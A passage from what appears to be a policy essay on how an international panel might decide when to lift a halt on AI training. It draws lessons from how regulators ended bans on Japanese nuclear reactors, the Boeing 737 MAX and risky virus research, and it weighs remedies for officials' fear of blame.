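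An earlier version by Montazerhodjat and Lo (2015) estimates that, of 25 major diseases, the 2.5% standard is too strict for 20 and too lenient for five, including diabetes and breast cancer. These figures depend on strong assumptions, such as that half of all drugs entering the trials work. Fear of blame would not explain a standard that is too lenient for some diseases. The study suggests instead that the thresholds for drug trials came from fields such as manufacturing and were applied regardless of how deadly a disease was. A resumption panel could make the same mistake if its treaty set one risk limit for every kind of training.

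### How three bans ended

Regulators and officials have lifted several bans, though at very different speeds, so experts do not always keep a ban in place to avoid blame.

| Ban | Who decided | Main conditions | Time until it ended |
|---|---|---|---|
| Japanese reactors after the 2011 Fukushima disaster | The nuclear regulator, then in practice the local governor | Meeting new standards on earthquakes, tsunamis and severe accidents | About four years for the first restart under the new rules, and almost 15 for the latest |
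| Boeing 737 MAX, grounded in the United States in March 2019 | The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) | New flight-control software, wiring changes and pilot training | 20 months |
| US funding for risky research on flu, SARS and MERS viruses, paused in October 2014 | White House and health officials, after advice from a biosecurity board | A new expert review of each risky project | 38 months |

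Japan's record gives critics the most support. According to *Mapa de las centrales nucleares de Japón en 2026* (2026), 15 reactors had restarted by October 2026. The U.S. Energy Information Administration counts another three with initial approval, six under review and eight whose owners haven't applied. World Nuclear Association's *Nuclear Power in Japan* shows that the owner of the Tomari 3 reactor applied in July 2013 and waited until July 2025 for approval. Much of the argument was over whether a fault beneath the plant was active. In 2024 the regulator rejected another reactor, Tsuruga 2, over a similar question.

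These delays did harm that few people noticed. Matthew Neidell, Shinsuke Uchida and Marcella Veronesi estimated that Japan's reactor shutdowns raised electricity prices, which led people to heat their homes less, and that at least 1,280 more people died as a result between 2011 and 2014. Nobody could identify which individuals had died because of the shutdowns. The regulator was responsible for only part of the wait, however. It approved reactor 6 at Kashiwazaki-Kariwa, the world's largest nuclear plant, in December 2017, but the reactor didn't restart until January 2026. The regulator barred the plant from operating for two years and eight months of that time because of security failures, and local politics accounted for much of the rest.

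Some of the regulator's suspicion was also justified. In January 2026 it stopped reviewing two reactors at the Hamaoka plant after the owner admitted falsifying earthquake data (Renewable Energy Institute, *Japan’s Nuclear Power Targets from Impossible (2030) to Hardly Achievable (2040)*, 2026). The owner withdrew its application in September. The regulator is not always strict, however. In 2020 a reactor at Sendai had to shut down because its owner had missed a deadline for building defenses against terrorism. In August 2026 the regulator extended such deadlines, which avoided a shutdown (Ziegler, *Japan verlängert die Fristen für Anti-Terror-Anlagen in Atomkraftwerken*, 2026).

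Japan's nuclear regulator has a mandate to judge safety, not the price of electricity. Under the formula, a regulator that felt none of the benefit would never permit anything, yet this one has approved 18 reactors. It could do so because it checks plants against written standards, and an owner that meets them has a strong claim to approval. A clear condition for relaxing the ban could protect an AI panel's decision in the same way, although nobody yet knows how to write one as specific as the reactor standards.

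The FAA had strong reason to fear blame over the Boeing 737 MAX. It had certified the plane before two crashes killed 346 people, and it grounded the plane later than most other regulators did. Yet it allowed flights to resume two months before European regulators and about a year before China's. Investigators had found out why the planes crashed, so the FAA could list the repairs it required. Boeing and the airlines were also losing billions of dollars, which made the cost of delay obvious. AI developers would press for a restart as hard as Boeing did, so a resumption panel might hear more about the cost of delay than the blame argument implies, but it would be much less likely to know of a specific fault that developers could repair.

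An agency that promotes the work it oversees may well end a ban too easily. In the virus case, the National Institutes of Health (NIH) funded the research and had a direct interest in seeing it continue. During the pause, it exempted about half of the 21 affected projects. In December 2017 it began accepting new proposals under a policy that required reviewers to judge whether a project's benefits justified its risks and whether a safer method could answer the same question. Critics thought the new reviews were too secretive, and in May 2025 President Trump ordered another pause.

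All three bans ended, so they can't show how often experts keep one for too long. A less flattering example is the lifetime ban that the FDA imposed in the 1980s, during the AIDS epidemic, on blood donations from men who had had sex with men. By the early 2000s blood tests could detect HIV within about two weeks of infection, but the FDA kept the lifetime ban until 2015. Infected blood had caused a scandal in several countries, but hardly anyone could trace a death to a donor the rule had turned away.

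### When waiting is right

Defenders of a cautious panel reply that it should demand more than a favorable balance of risk and benefit, because nobody can undo a catastrophe. Suppose the benefit is 1, the loss is 100 and the estimated risk is 0.8%. Resuming now is worth

1 − 0.008 × 100 = 0.2.

But suppose the 0.8% is an average. There is an 80% chance that training is harmless and a 20% chance that the risk is really 4%, and another year of tests would show which. If a year's delay costs a tenth of the benefit, waiting is worth

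0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72,

because the panel would resume only if training proved harmless. A critic who saw the panel refuse at 0.8% might accuse it of protecting itself, when it was only doing what Carpenter's model recommends.

One reply is that delay can also do permanent harm. Patients can die while waiting for a treatment. According to the Becker Friedman Institute, the economist Casey Mulligan estimated that a half-year delay in approving COVID-19 vaccines cost the United States about a trillion dollars, even though approval was unusually fast. During a long halt in AI training, chips would keep improving, so restarting could bring a larger and more dangerous jump in ability. A country outside the agreement might also use the time to build the first superintelligence, with fewer safeguards.

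In the example, waiting remains the better choice unless a year's delay destroys more than three-quarters of the benefit. This holds only if the tests settle the question. If they reveal nothing, the panel loses a tenth of the benefit and faces the same choice a year later. A panel that extends a halt should therefore say what it expects to learn and by when.

### Ways to offset the fear of blame

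A treaty could require the panel to report the harm from delay whenever it refuses to raise the limit. The report might estimate the medical and economic benefits lost and the chance that a state would leave the halt. If this raised the strength with which members feel the benefit from one-tenth to three-tenths of that of the loss, their limit would rise from 0.1% to 0.3%. But the FDA's circular answer in 1973 suggests that a regulator shouldn't judge whether it is being too cautious. A separate group of economists and scientists should write the estimate, without relying on developers, who would exaggerate the benefits.

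Fixed review dates prevent a regulator from putting off a decision indefinitely. Between 1980 and 1992, the FDA took an average of about two and a half years to review and approve a drug, according to *How Have User Fees Affected the FDA?* (Olson 2002). AIDS activists, other patient groups and drug companies protested the delays, and a 1992 law let the FDA collect fees from companies in return for faster reviews. Most applications got a deadline of 12 months, later cut to ten, and the most urgent got six months.

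Deadlines were also linked to more safety problems, though. *The Complications of Controlling Agency Time Discretion* (Carpenter, Chattopadhyay and colleagues, 2011) found that FDA approvals piled up just before deadlines. For drugs approved between 1993 and 2007, the odds of a later withdrawal for safety reasons were almost seven times as high if the FDA had approved the drug in the last two months before its deadline. The odds of a severe new warning were more than three times as high. FDA officials disputed a related earlier study, and harder cases may take longer to decide. But the pattern is worrying for AI, because the panel couldn't withdraw a model that others had already copied. The treaty should set a date for a published answer, allow that answer to be "not yet", and never tie the panel's funding to meeting the date.

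If a halt expires unless the panel renews it, the panel has to defend each extension. Members would probably fear blame just as much, since they would still be held responsible for any disaster that followed if they let the halt lapse. They might renew it out of habit, as the WHO has done with its polio recommendations. The halt would also end by default if the panel deadlocked.

Staged permission is more promising. Wardell wanted the FDA to rely less on a single yes-or-no decision and more on monitoring drugs after release. The NIH let some virus projects continue while holding back others. For AI, the panel could allow supervised training runs just above the limit. Its members would risk less blame at each small step, though a sudden jump in ability could still surprise them.

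Governments could also share responsibility by voting on each increase the panel approves. The FDA has long used outside advisers partly for this reason, and Seidman quotes one official who described outside advice as a way of "broadening responsibility". If sharing halved the blame panel members expected, the limit in the first example would double to 0.2%. But when responsibility is shared, each party can treat the other as responsible. When Japan's nuclear regulator cleared the Sendai plant in 2014, its chairman said that the plant met the standards but that he would not call it safe, while the government said it was relying on the regulator's judgment. An AI treaty could avoid this by having the panel sign a statement of the risk and governments sign a separate statement that they accept it.
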